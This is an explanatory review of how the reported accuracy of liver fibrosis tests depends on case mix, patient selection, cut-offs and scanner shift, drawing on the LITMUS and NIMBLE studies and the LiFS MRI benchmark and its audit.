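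In a sample of patients at F0 and F4 only, this test has an AUROC of 0.96. In a sample with equal numbers at F1, F2 and F3, half the pairs are one stage apart and half are two, so its AUROC is 0.73. A weaker test that rises by only 0.5 standard deviations per stage would have an AUROC of 0.92 on the first sample. If the weaker test's developers used the first sample and the better test's developers used the second, anyone comparing the two papers would choose the weaker test.

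The AUROC of real tests varies just as much depending on which patients are included. *Factors That Could Impact on Liver Fibrosis Staging by Transient Elastography* (Perazzo, Veloso and colleagues, 2015) describes an analysis of FibroTest with an AUROC of 0.67 for telling F1 from F2 and 0.98 for F0 from F4. It also cites a study in which adding healthy volunteers to a group of patients with hepatitis C raised elastography's AUROC for significant fibrosis from 0.76 to 0.83.

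### Correcting for case mix

Poynard, Halfon and colleagues (2007), in *Standardization of ROC Curve Areas for Diagnostic Evaluation of Liver Fibrosis Markers*, studied this effect in 1,312 patients with hepatitis C and proposed a correction. It uses the difference between the mean stage of the advanced group and that of the non-advanced group, or DANA. With equal numbers at all five stages and F2 as the cut-off, the two means are 3 and 0.5, so the DANA is 2.5. The correction adjusts every study to that value:

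adjusted AUROC = observed AUROC + 0.1056 × (2.5 − DANA).

The Obuchowski measure uses the whole scale instead of cutting it in two. It compares patients from every pair of different stages (F0 with F1, F0 with F2 and so on) and usually penalises each wrongly ranked pair of patients by 0.25 for each stage of difference between them. The score is 1 minus the average penalty. The table shows the results of both methods for the invented test with steps of 0.6 standard deviations.

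| Patients in the sample | AUROC for F2 or higher | DANA | Adjusted AUROC | Obuchowski measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0 and F4 only | 0.96 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Equal numbers at F0–F4 | 0.84 | 2.5 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Equal numbers at F1–F3 | 0.73 | 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The DANA adjustment works well here for the two ordinary samples but overcorrects the extreme one. It assumes that the AUROC rises in a straight line as the groups move apart, but the rise slows as the AUROC approaches 1. The Obuchowski measure still changes a little because I weighted each pair of stages by its number of patients. Both methods treat every step between stages as equal, although the amount of scar does not rise evenly.

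Obuchowski values also look high compared with AUROCs. With equal numbers of patients at each stage, random guessing would score 0.75, compared with 0.5 for an AUROC. Researchers also choose the penalties. *Diagnostic accuracy and clinical utility of a new noninvasive index*, a study of liver fat in hepatitis B, used a penalty of 0.5 for neighbouring grades, which makes small errors count for more.

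The DANA explains much of the variation between studies of FibroTest. *Meta-analyses of FibroTest diagnostic value in chronic liver disease* (Poynard, Morra and colleagues, 2007) pooled 30 studies whose AUROCs varied more than chance would explain (p = 0.001). After adjustment for the DANA, the variation was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.19). The adjustment also raised the mean AUROC from 0.80 to 0.84, because most samples had a DANA below 2.5. Thierry Poynard invented FibroTest and has a stake in the company that sells it, as *Applicability and precautions of use of liver injury biomarker FibroTest* discloses, so he benefits from a correction that usually raises its score.

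The correction is also easy to misapply. Sebastiani, Castera and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of liver disease aetiology and the stages of hepatic fibrosis*, used it for several tests in 2,411 patients. They adjusted the AUROCs for detecting cirrhosis using the DANA for significant fibrosis, 1.90, which added 0.06 to every score. Their stage counts give a DANA of about 2.59 for cirrhosis, which should have lowered the scores by 0.01. The adjustment raised the AUROC for the ratio of two liver enzymes from 0.54 (95% interval 0.48–0.60), no better than chance, to 0.60 (0.54–0.66), which appears slightly better than chance.

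### LITMUS: 17 tests, with FIB-4 as the baseline

Testing several markers on the same patients removes most of these problems. It also allows a comparison with FIB-4, a score that any doctor can calculate from a patient's age and routine blood results:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) ÷ (platelet count × √ALT).

AST and ALT are enzymes that leak from damaged liver cells, and platelet counts tend to fall as scarring advances. A 60-year-old with an AST of 50, an ALT of 49 and a platelet count of 200 has a FIB-4 score of 2.14, above the usual limit of 1.3 for ruling out advanced fibrosis. A new test that costs more than FIB-4 should at least perform better.

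*Biomarkers for staging fibrosis and non-alcoholic steatohepatitis in non-alcoholic fatty liver disease* (Vali, Lee and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 17 markers and scores for LITMUS, a European research consortium. Hospitals in 13 countries had recruited the 966 patients between 2010 and 2017. Most had come to the hospital because of abnormal liver blood tests or a fatty liver on ultrasound, and all had a biopsy as part of their ordinary care. A central laboratory measured the newer blood markers, but expert pathologists at each hospital read that hospital's biopsies, using a scoring system shared by all the hospitals.

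The main target was "at-risk MASH", which 35% of the patients had. It means MASH with a NAS of at least 4 and fibrosis of F2 or higher. Vali and colleagues decided in advance that an acceptable test needed an AUROC significantly above 0.80. The table shows some of the results, with 95% intervals for each marker.

| Test | Patients | At-risk MASH | FIB-4 in the same patients | Advanced fibrosis | FIB-4 in the same patients |
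|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SomaSignal | 264 | 0.81 (0.75–0.86) | 0.66 | 0.90 (0.86–0.94) | 0.72 |
| ADAPT | 444 | 0.77 (0.73–0.81) | 0.73 | 0.85 (0.81–0.89) | 0.76 |
| MACK-3 | 538 | 0.76 (0.71–0.80) | 0.69 | 0.74 (0.69–0.79) | 0.76 |
| FibroScan stiffness | 632 | 0.74 (0.70–0.78) | 0.66 | 0.83 (0.80–0.86) | 0.73 |
| PRO-C3 | 444 | 0.68 (0.63–0.74) | 0.73 | 0.75 (0.70–0.80) | 0.76 |
| ELF | 919 | 0.67 (0.63–0.71) | 0.68 | 0.80 (0.76–0.83) | 0.77 |

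SomaSignal, ADAPT and FibroScan passed for advanced fibrosis, but no test passed for at-risk MASH. SomaSignal combines measurements of 35 blood proteins using statistical models that its developers trained on biopsy results. ADAPT combines age, diabetes status and platelet count with PRO-C3, a fragment that the body releases as it makes new collagen. FibroScan is an elastography device.

The blood samples were small, so the researchers could not run every test on every patient. FIB-4's AUROC for at-risk MASH ranged from 0.66 to 0.73, depending on which patients had results for the test it was being compared with. The raw AUROCs therefore do not rank the tests reliably, even within LITMUS. For example, ADAPT had a higher AUROC than FibroScan, but it beat FIB-4 by only 0.04 in its patients, while FibroScan beat FIB-4 by 0.08 in a different group.

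The missing results also made the pass mark harder to reach. Vali and colleagues had calculated that with 966 patients, a test with a true AUROC of 0.85 would have at least an 80% chance of passing. With only 264 patients with SomaSignal results, that chance was about even. SomaSignal's failure on at-risk MASH is therefore weak evidence that it isn't accurate enough.

### NIMBLE: five panels and a lower bar

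NIMBLE is a US project involving the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, the FDA, universities and 14 companies. In *Diagnostic performance of circulating biomarkers for non-alcoholic steatohepatitis* (2023), Sanyal, Shankar and colleagues used stored blood from the NASH CRN's patients. They selected 1,073 of the network's 4,094 participants to get a fairly even spread of fibrosis stages, though only 114 had F1, compared with 277 who had F3. The network's pathology committee had read all the biopsies without seeing the clinical or laboratory data.

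To pass, a panel had to reach an AUROC of at least 0.7 and perform significantly better than a cheap comparator, which was ALT for disease activity and FIB-4 for fibrosis.

| Test | At-risk MASH | Advanced fibrosis | Cirrhosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIB-4 | 0.704 (0.671–0.737) | 0.789 (0.758–0.819) | 0.810 (0.770–0.850) |
| NIS4 | 0.815 (0.786–0.844) | 0.788 (0.757–0.820) | 0.725 (0.681–0.760) |
| ELF | Not an intended use | 0.835 (0.807–0.863) | 0.855 (0.818–0.892) |
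| FibroMeter VCTE | Not an intended use | 0.858 (0.814–0.902) | 0.897 (0.843–0.951) |
| PRO-C3 | Not an intended use | 0.764 (0.732–0.795) | 0.728 (0.685–0.770) |

NIS4, which combines four blood markers, passed for at-risk MASH. ELF and FibroMeter VCTE, which combines liver stiffness with blood results, passed for every level of fibrosis. PRO-C3 did not beat FIB-4 at any level. The fifth panel, OWLiver, gives only a category, so it has no AUROC. It detected MASH with 77% sensitivity and 67% specificity.

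The published figures for PRO-C3 are inconsistent. The paper's text gives 0.809 for advanced fibrosis, but its table lists that figure under significant fibrosis. The conference abstract, *The Nimble Stage 1 Study Validates Diagnostic Circulating Biomarkers for Nonalcoholic Steatohepatitis*, gives 0.81 for cirrhosis, with the same interval that the later table lists for FIB-4. These look like copying errors, and PRO-C3 fails with either set of numbers.

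### Why the two studies seem to disagree

NIMBLE appears to have found a blood test for at-risk MASH when LITMUS did not, mostly because the two studies set different pass marks. The best AUROC was about 0.81 in both. NIS4 would have failed in LITMUS because its confidence interval extends below 0.80, and SomaSignal clearly beat FIB-4, as NIMBLE required of fibrosis tests.

Tests used in both studies gave similar results. For advanced fibrosis, the AUROC of FIB-4 was 0.77 in LITMUS and 0.79 in NIMBLE, compared with 0.75 and 0.76 for PRO-C3 and 0.80 and 0.84 for ELF. Vali and colleagues urge caution because the distribution of fibrosis stages differed between the studies. However, the DANA for advanced fibrosis works out at 2.47 in LITMUS and 2.35 in NIMBLE, a difference that would change an AUROC by only about 0.01.

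The difference in disease activity matters more, and neither the DANA nor the Obuchowski measure corrects for it. In NIMBLE, NIS4 had identical AUROC, sensitivity and specificity for a NAS of 4 or more and for at-risk MASH. Patients at F0 and F1 had an average NAS of 2.5, so almost none of them can have had high activity without significant fibrosis. In LITMUS, about a quarter of all patients had a NAS of 4 or more but did not have at-risk MASH. A test for at-risk MASH has difficulty classifying these patients correctly, and NIMBLE seems to have had hardly any of them.

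### Patients whom doctors chose to biopsy

Both studies include only people who had a biopsy. In some other studies, the result of the test being evaluated affects who has a biopsy. *An Assessment of the Feasibility, Patient Acceptance, and Performance*, a review of elastography, lists one study in which 71 of 171 patients with high liver stiffness had a biopsy, and another that biopsied only patients whose scans suggested advanced fibrosis or cirrhosis.

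Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have advanced fibrosis, and a test is 80% sensitive and 80% specific. Doctors biopsy 90% of the patients who test positive and 10% of those who test negative.

| | All patients | Patients with a biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, test positive | 160 | 144 |
| Diseased, test negative | 40 | 4 |
| Not diseased, test positive | 160 | 144 |
| Not diseased, test negative | 640 | 64 |
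| Sensitivity | 80% | 97% |
| Specificity | 80% | 31% |

The test seems to miss almost nobody because the patients it missed rarely had a biopsy. The predictive values are still correct for this clinic, at 50% for a positive result and 94% for a negative one, because doctors chose whom to biopsy by the test result alone. Researchers who know everyone's test result can use those values to calculate the true sensitivity and specificity, but not if doctors also considered unrecorded factors, such as how ill a patient looked.

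Patient selection can also put the comparator at a disadvantage. According to *Screening for NAFLD*, doctors used to choose patients for biopsy mainly by their liver blood tests. If most patients in a study have a raised ALT, ALT is less able to distinguish between them, and a new test can outperform it more easily than in a general clinic.

A test's predictive values no longer apply when it is used in primary care, where far fewer people are ill. In NIMBLE, ELF had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 70% for advanced fibrosis. Since 44% of NIMBLE's patients had advanced fibrosis, about 68% of positive results would be correct. Sanyal and colleagues put the prevalence in primary care at 1%. Among 1,000 people there, ELF would detect eight of the ten with advanced fibrosis and give 295 false positives, so fewer than 3% of positive results would be correct.

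They also note that negative predictive values stay at 98% or more in primary care. These values are high mainly because 99% of these people do not have advanced fibrosis. A negative ELF result lowers the risk from 10 in 1,000 to about 3 in 1,000.

These projections assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but primary care has more people with no scarring and fewer with cirrhosis. *Screening for NAFLD* therefore predicts lower sensitivity and higher specificity there. Even if ELF's specificity rose to 90%, the test would produce about 12 false alarms for every case it found. Direct evidence is hard to obtain because taking biopsies from symptom-free people at low risk would be unethical, so *Determining the Target Population That Would Most Benefit from Screening* used magnetic resonance elastography as its reference standard.

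A test can also be less accurate in some groups of patients. In LITMUS, the ABC3D score, which gives points for diabetes, had an AUROC for at-risk MASH of 0.74 in people without diabetes and 0.56 in people with it. Diabetes was twice as common in patients with at-risk MASH, so part of the score's overall performance must have come from separating people with diabetes from people without it. *Precision in Liver Diagnosis*, a later analysis of the same 966 patients, argues for different thresholds in different subgroups.

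### Cut-offs and company interests

NIMBLE reported sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off that maximised their sum in its own patients. This tends to overstate a test's accuracy, because the chosen cut-off performs best partly by luck. For a useless test tried on 50 patients with the disease and 50 without, sensitivity and specificity at the best cut-off would average about 56% instead of 50%. The bias is smaller in a study as large as NIMBLE.

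Vali and colleagues chose cut-offs for a different purpose, which was to reduce the many biopsies that drug trials perform on patients who turn out not to qualify. They looked for cut-offs at which no more than a third of biopsied patients would fail to qualify. With SomaSignal, which did best, 35 of every 100 patients would test positive and have a biopsy, and 24 of those 35 would have at-risk MASH. Taking biopsies from all 100 would find 35 patients with at-risk MASH. No cut-off for FIB-4 or ELF met the target.

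Some of these cut-offs depend on very few patients. The one for PRO-C4, another collagen marker, is based on about 19 true positives and seven false positives, so one or two more false positives would have broken the limit. Vali and colleagues recommend checking the cut-offs in other patients before anyone uses them.

Companies were closely involved in both projects. SomaLogic paid for the SomaSignal tests in LITMUS, and employees of SomaLogic and of Nordic Bioscience, which makes the PRO-C3 test, were among the authors. Academic epidemiologists did the analysis. In NIMBLE, the test makers' laboratories received coded samples, and an outside statistics firm analyzed the results according to a fixed plan, without the makers' involvement. These safeguards make it hard to tamper with a result, but they do not affect which tests are compared. NIS4 was not in the LITMUS study and SomaSignal was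 not in NIMBLE, so neither study compared the two best blood tests for at-risk MASH with each other.

### Newer comparisons and machine learning

LITMUS has since run a prospective study with central biopsy reading. *Prospective validation of imaging and serum diagnostic biomarkers of steatohepatitis and fibrosis* (Pavlides, Vali and colleagues, 2026) compared scans and blood tests in 357 patients. NIS2+, a successor to NIS4, had the highest AUROC of the blood tests for at-risk MASH at 0.82, but again this was not significantly above the preset minimum. The similar score in a new group of patients suggests that NIMBLE's unusual case mix does not fully explain NIS4's result there. Magnetic resonance elastography had an AUROC of 0.91 for advanced fibrosis, which was significantly above the preset minimum, but only 0.75 for at-risk MASH.

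*Simplified definition and imaging-based stratification of at-risk MASH using magnetic resonance elastography* (2026) reported an AUROC of 0.91 for at-risk MASH with the same kind of scan in 413 patients. FIB-4 also did better in these patients (0.78, compared with about 0.70 in LITMUS and NIMBLE), so they were probably easier to classify. In the study by Pavlides and colleagues, 72% of patients had fibrosis of F2 or higher, and stiffness does little to show which of them also have active MASH.

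Comparing machine-learning models raises the same difficulties. In *Machine learning models of noninvasive tests to predict metabolic dysfunction–associated steatohepatitis*, Loomba, Taub and colleagues (2026) trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on data from 1,970 people screened for trials of resmetirom. For MASH with F2 or F3 fibrosis, a model using routine blood tests and FibroScan had an AUROC of 0.79, while a model with all 37 predictors, including MRI, had an AUROC of 0.75. Many patients had no MRI, so the larger model used fewer and different patients, which could explain why it scored lower despite having more information. Loomba and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two.

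Two features of the study may have raised the scores. People could qualify for screening based on a recent FibroScan, which is also one of the model's predictors. Most of the patients with cirrhosis had already been diagnosed by an older biopsy, and known cirrhosis may be easier to recognise than undiagnosed cirrhosis. The labels are also unusual because Loomba and colleagues, some of whom work for resmetirom's maker, Madrigal, counted 165 patients at stage 1b as F2. They argued that the two groups have similar liver stiffness and progress at a similar rate. The model therefore has a different target from NIS4 or SomaSignal. So far, the researchers have tested it only by cross-validation, repeatedly training it on three-quarters of the patients and testing it on the rest.

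*Artificial Intelligence for Fibrosis Diagnosis in Metabolic-Dysfunction-Associated Steatotic Liver Disease* (2026), a systematic review, finds that AI models consistently outperform FIB-4 but that few have been externally validated. These comparisons may overstate the gain. Researchers derived FIB-4 from patients with HIV and hepatitis C and fixed its formula in 2006, while a new model has usually been trained on data from the same hospitals, pathologists and laboratories as its test data.

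Stefanakis and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Machine learning-based prediction model for drug target identification and MASH improvement*. Their models had an AUROC of about 0.89 for F2–F3 fibrosis and beat 23 existing tests, even after the researchers chose new cut-offs for those tests. They also checked the models in a second group of patients. Developers could go further by fitting a simple formula, using FIB-4's four inputs, to the new model's training data. If that formula closes most of the gap between FIB-4 and the new model, the model's advantage came mainly from being trained on local patients.

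## Liver MRI on an unseen scanner: the LiFS benchmark and its audit

A model that reads scans can lose accuracy at a new hospital even when the patients are similar, because the images change. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) has no standard brightness scale, so the same liver can look different on machines from different makers or with different magnetic field strengths. Many published accuracy figures come from tests that don't measure this problem. *Imaging-Based Staging of Hepatic Fibrosis in Patients with Hepatitis B* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.90 for cirrhosis, but one machine in Shanghai had scanned all 132 patients, including the 40 in the test set.

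*MERIT* (2024) reported 0.86 in 703 patients from four scanners. It used fourfold cross-validation, which trains and tests the model on images from the same scanners unless the patients are split by scanner.

### The benchmark and its labels

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Has AI Come in Liver Fibrosis Staging?*, tested nine models on patients from a hospital and scanner that had supplied no training data. Their benchmark, LiFS, covers 610 patients from three Chinese hospitals and four scanners. Developers had 360 patients from three of the scanners for training, and 60 for tuning. The test set had 120 patients from those three scanners and 70 from the fourth. Most patients had seven sets of images, four of them taken after an injection of gadoxetic acid, a contrast agent that working liver cells absorb.

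LiFS grew out of LiQA, an earlier competition dataset described in *Liver Fibrosis Quantification and Analysis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). LiQA had 440 patients, and a quarter of its 160 test patients came from an unseen scanner. The winning method's AUROC for cirrhosis fell from 0.77 on the 30 patients used for tuning to 0.65 on the test set. Thirty patients are too few for a precise comparison, but the fall was an early sign that tuning results might overstate performance on new patients.

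The LiFS labels are Scheuer stages S1 to S4, from a biopsy or surgical specimen taken within three months of the scan. The dataset has no patients at S0. Liu and colleagues write that the time limit ensures "clinical consistency and reliability". It limits how much the disease could change between the scan and the biopsy or surgery, but it does not affect whether the pathologist staged the slide correctly.

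The paper does not name the pathologists, give their number or report how well they agreed. It also does not state how many labels came from surgery. A surgical specimen is far larger than a needle core, so the labels may be more reliable at a hospital that operated on more of its patients. The LiQA paper describes its labels in almost the same words. Zheng and colleagues, who worked at the hospital that supplied much of the data, define the stages but do not identify who assigned them.

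### Nine models on a new scanner

The table gives AUROCs for cirrhosis (S4 against S1–S3) when the models and two radiologists could use the contrast images.

| Model or reader | Familiar scanners | Unseen scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University, first team | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| University of Nottingham | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| University College London | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Shandong University | 0.81 | 0.61 |
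| National Center for Nanoscience and Technology | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Northwest University | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University, second team | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Huaqiao University | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| University of Birmingham | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Median of the nine models | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Radiologist with eight years' experience | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Radiologist with three years' experience | 0.74 | 0.64 |

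The nine models' rankings on familiar scanners and on the new scanner were almost unrelated (rank correlation −0.1). The model that did best on familiar scanners did no better than chance on the new one, and a hospital would have got better results there, on average, by picking a model at random. The model that did worst on familiar scanners came second on the new one.

The model that did best on the new scanner was also the simplest. In *Multi-modal Liver Segmentation and Fibrosis Staging Using Real-world MRI Images*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2025) fed 32 measurements of the liver's shape, texture and brightness to a random forest. This result does not establish that simple measurements carry over better than deep learning, because the same team's AUROC on the same 70 patients was 0.57 without the contrast images. Huaqiao University's model improved without them, from 0.50 to 0.72.

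Liu and colleagues also looked for design choices that help by retraining a standard network with one feature changed at a time, such as how it combined the different images. They trained each version from five random starting points. None of the 14 effects they tested was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When only the starting point changed, the standard network's AUROC on the new scanner varied with a standard deviation of up to 0.07, so a single training run is weak evidence of whether a design is better.

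### Splitting the loss into case mix and remainder

Part of the loss could come from case mix. S1 is usually the easiest stage to tell from cirrhosis, and patients at S1 made up 41 of the 57 without cirrhosis (72%) on the familiar scanners but only 5 of 23 (22%) on the unseen hospital's scanner.

Liu and colleagues separated this effect from the rest of the loss by reweighting the patients from the familiar scanners. They gave patients at S1 less weight and patients at S2 or S3 more, so that the mix of stages among patients without cirrhosis matched the unseen hospital's. By the counts above, a patient at S1 would have a weight of about 0.3, and one at S2 or S3 about 2.8 on average. Patients with cirrhosis needed no reweighting because they were all at the same stage.

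On familiar scanners, a hypothetical model ranks a patient with cirrhosis above one at S1 in 82% of pairs, and above one at S2 or S3 in 70%. On the new scanner, its AUROC is 0.59.

| Step | Calculation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scanners | 0.72 × 0.82 + 0.28 × 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Familiar scanners, reweighted | 0.22 × 0.82 + 0.78 × 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Unseen scanner | Measured directly | 0.59 |

The total loss is 0.20. Case mix accounts for 0.06 of it (from 0.79 to 0.73), and the remaining 0.14 is the fall from 0.73 to 0.59.

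The real results were similar. Across the nine models and two standard networks that Liu and colleagues trained themselves, the median loss was 19.6 points (hundredths of AUROC). The median case-mix part was 6.0 points and the median remainder was 13.7. These don't add up to exactly 19.6 because each figure is a separate median.

Case mix explains about a third of the typical loss, but this estimate is imprecise because only 16 test patients from the familiar scanners were at S2 or S3, and the reweighting counts each of them nearly three times. The loss that remained after reweighting ranged from −5.3 to 33.3 points across the 11 models, and its confidence interval excluded zero for only three of them.

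The remainder also measures more than the scanner's effect, because it includes everything that changed at the unseen hospital apart from the recorded stage, such as field strength, imaging protocol and the severity of disease within a stage. It would also include any difference in how the pathologists staged the slides.

Comparing two scanners within one hospital comes closer to isolating the effect of the equipment. Two of the familiar scanners were in the same hospital and had the same field strength, yet the models' AUROCs differed between them by a median of 12.2 points. The two radiologists' AUROCs differed by 5.5 and 5.8 points. Chance contributes a good deal to these differences, since three scanners had only 120 test patients between them, but the models seem to have been more sensitive than the radiologists to the change of scanner.

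### A ranking that rests on five patients

The benchmark's other task was to separate S1 from S2–S4. The unseen scanner's data included only five patients at S1 and 65 at higher stages, so the AUROC is calculated from 325 pairs of one S1 patient and one higher-stage patient. Each S1 patient appears in 65 of those pairs and therefore determines a fifth of the AUROC.

Suppose a model ranks four of the five patients perfectly but ranks the fifth as more severe than everyone else. Its AUROC is 260/325, or 0.80. If another pathologist then restaged the fifth patient's slide as S2, the AUROC would rise to 1.00. A second model that had placed this patient correctly under the original label would score higher than the first model before the restaging and lower after it.

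Without contrast images, the nine models' AUROCs on this task ranged from 0.31 to 0.86. The University of Nottingham's model had the highest, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71–1.00. Liu and colleagues sensibly decline to rank the models on these results.

Accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly, is even less informative. A model that calls every patient S2 or higher is right about 65 of the 70, or 92.86%. Ten of the 22 accuracy figures for this task were exactly 92.86%. Zhou and colleagues report that their model's AUROC with contrast fell from 0.78 to 0.48 on the new scanner while its accuracy rose to 92.86%. The model may have called every patient S2 or higher, which is a simpler explanation than their suggestion that some of their measurements may have compensated for others that failed.

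### How the radiologists fared

The two radiologists scored each patient's fibrosis from 1 to 7, without knowing the biopsy result or which scans came from the new hospital. With contrast images, the senior radiologist's AUROC for cirrhosis fell 15.2 points on the new scanner, and the junior's fell 9.8. The median model lost 4.4 points more than the senior radiologist, so most of its loss was not specific to AI.

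Without contrast images, the senior radiologist's AUROC was nearly the same on familiar and unseen scanners (0.77 and 0.78), while the median model's fell from 0.80 to 0.59. The case that a new scanner reduces AI's performance more than people's depends largely on this comparison, and on one person, since the junior radiologist's AUROC also fell, from 0.70 to 0.55.

The radiologists also agreed less with each other at the new hospital. On contrast-enhanced MRI, their quadratic weighted kappa fell from 0.66 to 0.32. Wrong biopsy labels can lower an AUROC but cannot explain this drop, because this kappa compares the radiologists only with each other. The patients or the images must therefore have differed. One possible difference is a narrower range of disease at the new hospital, which would also lower kappa.

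On familiar scanners, the best model beat the junior radiologist at detecting cirrhosis, both with and without contrast. These were the only two of 32 comparisons between models and radiologists that remained significant after correction. No model significantly beat the senior radiologist. The correction did not account for choosing the best of nine models on the same test patients, which favours the models. If nine equally good models were each tested on a separate group of patients of this size, the highest measured AUROC would exceed their true AUROC by about six points on average, by chance. Testing all nine on the same patients reduces this effect but does not remove it.

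### The empty crops

*Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, 2026) examines how the choice of test can hide a fault. It uses 460 labelled LiFS examinations from three scanners, A, B1 and B2. The audit may have used a different release of the data, because it has 40 more examinations than the training and tuning sets that Liu and colleagues describe, and its scanner models do not match those in the LiQA paper.

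The audit compared two kinds of model. One was a deep network that took the last set of contrast images as input. The other was a random forest, adapted from Zhou and colleagues' design, that used 198 measurements from all seven sets of images. For most of these measurements, a program first cropped each image to the liver.

The researchers had originally tested the forest by fivefold cross-validation with the scanners mixed, and its AUROC for cirrhosis on scanner B2 was 0.73. When they trained it only on scanners A and B1, its AUROC on B2 was 0.17. A score so far below chance meant that the forest had learned a pattern in the A and B1 data that did not hold on B2.

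They traced the problem to the cropping program. For some image orientations it placed the crop outside the liver, which left it empty in 115 of the 460 examinations, and 189 of the 198 measurements defaulted to zero. The empty crops were not spread evenly between patients with and without cirrhosis:

| Scanner | Cirrhosis among empty crops | Cirrhosis among other examinations |
|---|---|---|
| A and B1 | 74 of 93 (80%) | 126 of 294 (43%) |
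| B2 | 0 of 22 (0%) | 38 of 51 (75%) |

A forest trained on A and B1 could learn that a row of zeros means cirrhosis, a rule that is always wrong on B2. Used alone, this rule would have an AUROC of 0.19 on B2, close to the forest's 0.17, while the opposite rule would have an AUROC of 0.81.

The fault didn't show up in mixed cross-validation because the training data included other B2 patients with empty crops. The forest could learn that zeros meant cirrhosis on two scanners and no cirrhosis on the third. When the researchers corrected the crops, the forest's AUROC on B2 under mixed testing fell from 0.73 to 0.57, so the error had been raising the score. With the corrected crops and B2 held out, the forest scored 0.52.

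Pritha and colleagues then deliberately damaged the corrected data to see whether mixed testing would miss other faults. They zeroed or shifted the measurements for 10%, 25% or 50% of one scanner's examinations, in 24 ways. The forest's overall score never changed by more than 0.013 under mixed testing, but it fell by up to 0.090 when the damaged scanner was held out. Some kinds of damage raised the mixed-testing score on the damaged scanner because they affected patients with cirrhosis more often, so the damage itself indicated the stage.

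### Leakage and the scanner as a clue

Data leakage occurs when information that a model would not have in real use enters its training and raises its test score. This often happens when images from one patient are in both the training and the test set. Pritha and colleagues demonstrated it on small patches cut from slides of lymph nodes. A general-purpose image model detected tumour with an AUROC of 0.998 when they divided the patches at random, but only 0.849 when they kept each patient's patches together. The scores of two models designed for pathology fell by at most 0.015.

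Mixing scanners can let a model use the scanner as a clue to the stage. This is not leakage in this strict sense, since no test patient's label enters the training. Zhou and colleagues gave their model the scanner's identity as an input to help it adjust for differences between machines. In its training data, 42% of scanner A's patients were at S1, compared with 5% of B2's, so the identity alone helps to predict the stage. Leaving the identity out would not solve the problem, because a program in the audit could identify the scanner from the forest's measurements with 96% accuracy.

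For example, suppose 80 of 100 patients on one scanner have cirrhosis, and 20 of 100 on another. A model that detects only the scanner could give every patient on the first a high score and every patient on the second a low one. It would correctly rank 6,400 of the 10,000 pairs of a patient with cirrhosis and one without, tie 3,200 and get 400 wrong, for an AUROC of 0.80.

### Leaving one scanner out

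Leave-one-scanner-out testing removes this advantage. For each scanner, researchers train a model on data from all the others and test it on that scanner. Each patient's score therefore comes from a model that has not trained on labelled images from that patient's scanner.

Pritha and colleagues combined the results into a within-scanner concordance index:

index = (correctly ranked pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs,

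where each pair consists of two patients from the same scanner at different stages. A pair is correctly ranked if the patient at the higher stage has the higher score. The index is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect order. The model in the example above, which knows only the scanner, would tie every pair and score 0.5.

The index also uses all four stages, so no result depends on the five patients at S1 on scanner B2. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of patients, so scanner B1, which supplied half the patients, supplies about 60% of the pairs, while B2 supplies well under 10%. A model could fail completely on B2 and still have a respectable index, so the result for each scanner needs to appear beside the index.

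| Model | Scanners mixed | One scanner left out |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 0.750 | 0.646 |
| Random forest | 0.723 | 0.561 |
| Average of the two | 0.754 | 0.625 |

When the training and test data both included all the scanners, the deep network and the forest did not differ significantly, and averaging their predictions gave slightly better results than either alone. A developer would have had no reason to prefer the network, and might have chosen the forest because it is easier to interpret. But when the models were tested on a scanner left out of training, the forest did significantly worse than the network (p = 0.003).

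The average of the two models would have scored higher than the network on an alternative summary, the mean AUROC over three scanners and two tasks (0.651 against 0.627). That lead came from the task of finding S2 or higher on B2, where the AUROC depends on the five patients at S1. Without that result, the network leads by 0.639 to 0.628.

The audit has an important advantage over the LiFS comparison because it tests the same patients with and without their scanner represented in the training data. On scanner A, the deep network's AUROC for cirrhosis was 0.84 when its training data included other patients from A and 0.57 when it did not. Because the test patients and their labels were identical, neither case mix nor errors in the test labels can explain the drop. The training set was somewhat smaller without A, but that is unlikely to account for a difference of 0.27.

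Scanner B2 is a less reliable test. The network's AUROC there was higher when its training excluded B2 (0.72) than when it included B2 (0.59). Pritha and colleagues had checked their models on B2 during earlier development, so B2 was not unseen even when left out of training, and they may have chosen a design that happened to suit it. Chance also matters, as the AUROC on B2 ranged from 0.48 to 0.73 between individual training runs.

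### What harmonisation failed to fix

Harmonisation adjusts measurements to remove differences between scanners. Pritha and colleagues tried three methods on the forest. They rescaled each measurement to the same average and spread on every scanner, replaced it with the patient's rank on that scanner, or applied ComBat, a widely used statistical correction. None of these methods needs biopsy results, but all need a batch of scans from the new scanner before the model can score anyone.

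The forest's index was 0.561 without harmonisation and 0.559, 0.554 and 0.584 with the three methods. A program could still identify the scanner almost perfectly after rescaling or ComBat, presumably because measurements can have equal averages and spreads but differ in other ways.

Harmonisation can also remove real differences between patients. Suppose a texture measurement averages 10 in patients without cirrhosis and 20 in patients with it, on every scanner. Cirrhosis was present in 38% of scanner A's patients and 61% of B1's, so the overall averages would be 13.8 and 16.1. Making these averages equal would move two identical patients, one on each scanner, 2.3 units apart. Adjusting for each patient's stage could avoid this, but on a new scanner the stage is what the model has to predict.

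Changes to the deep network did not help either. In one version, Pritha and colleagues penalised the network during training if the scanner could be identified from its internal data. This made the scanner harder to identify, but the index barely changed, from 0.646 to 0.640. Adding random variations in brightness, blur and noise to the training images gave 0.609, and adding two other types of image gave 0.562. Across 13 versions of the models, how easily a program could identify the scanner did not predict how well the model worked on a new scanner.

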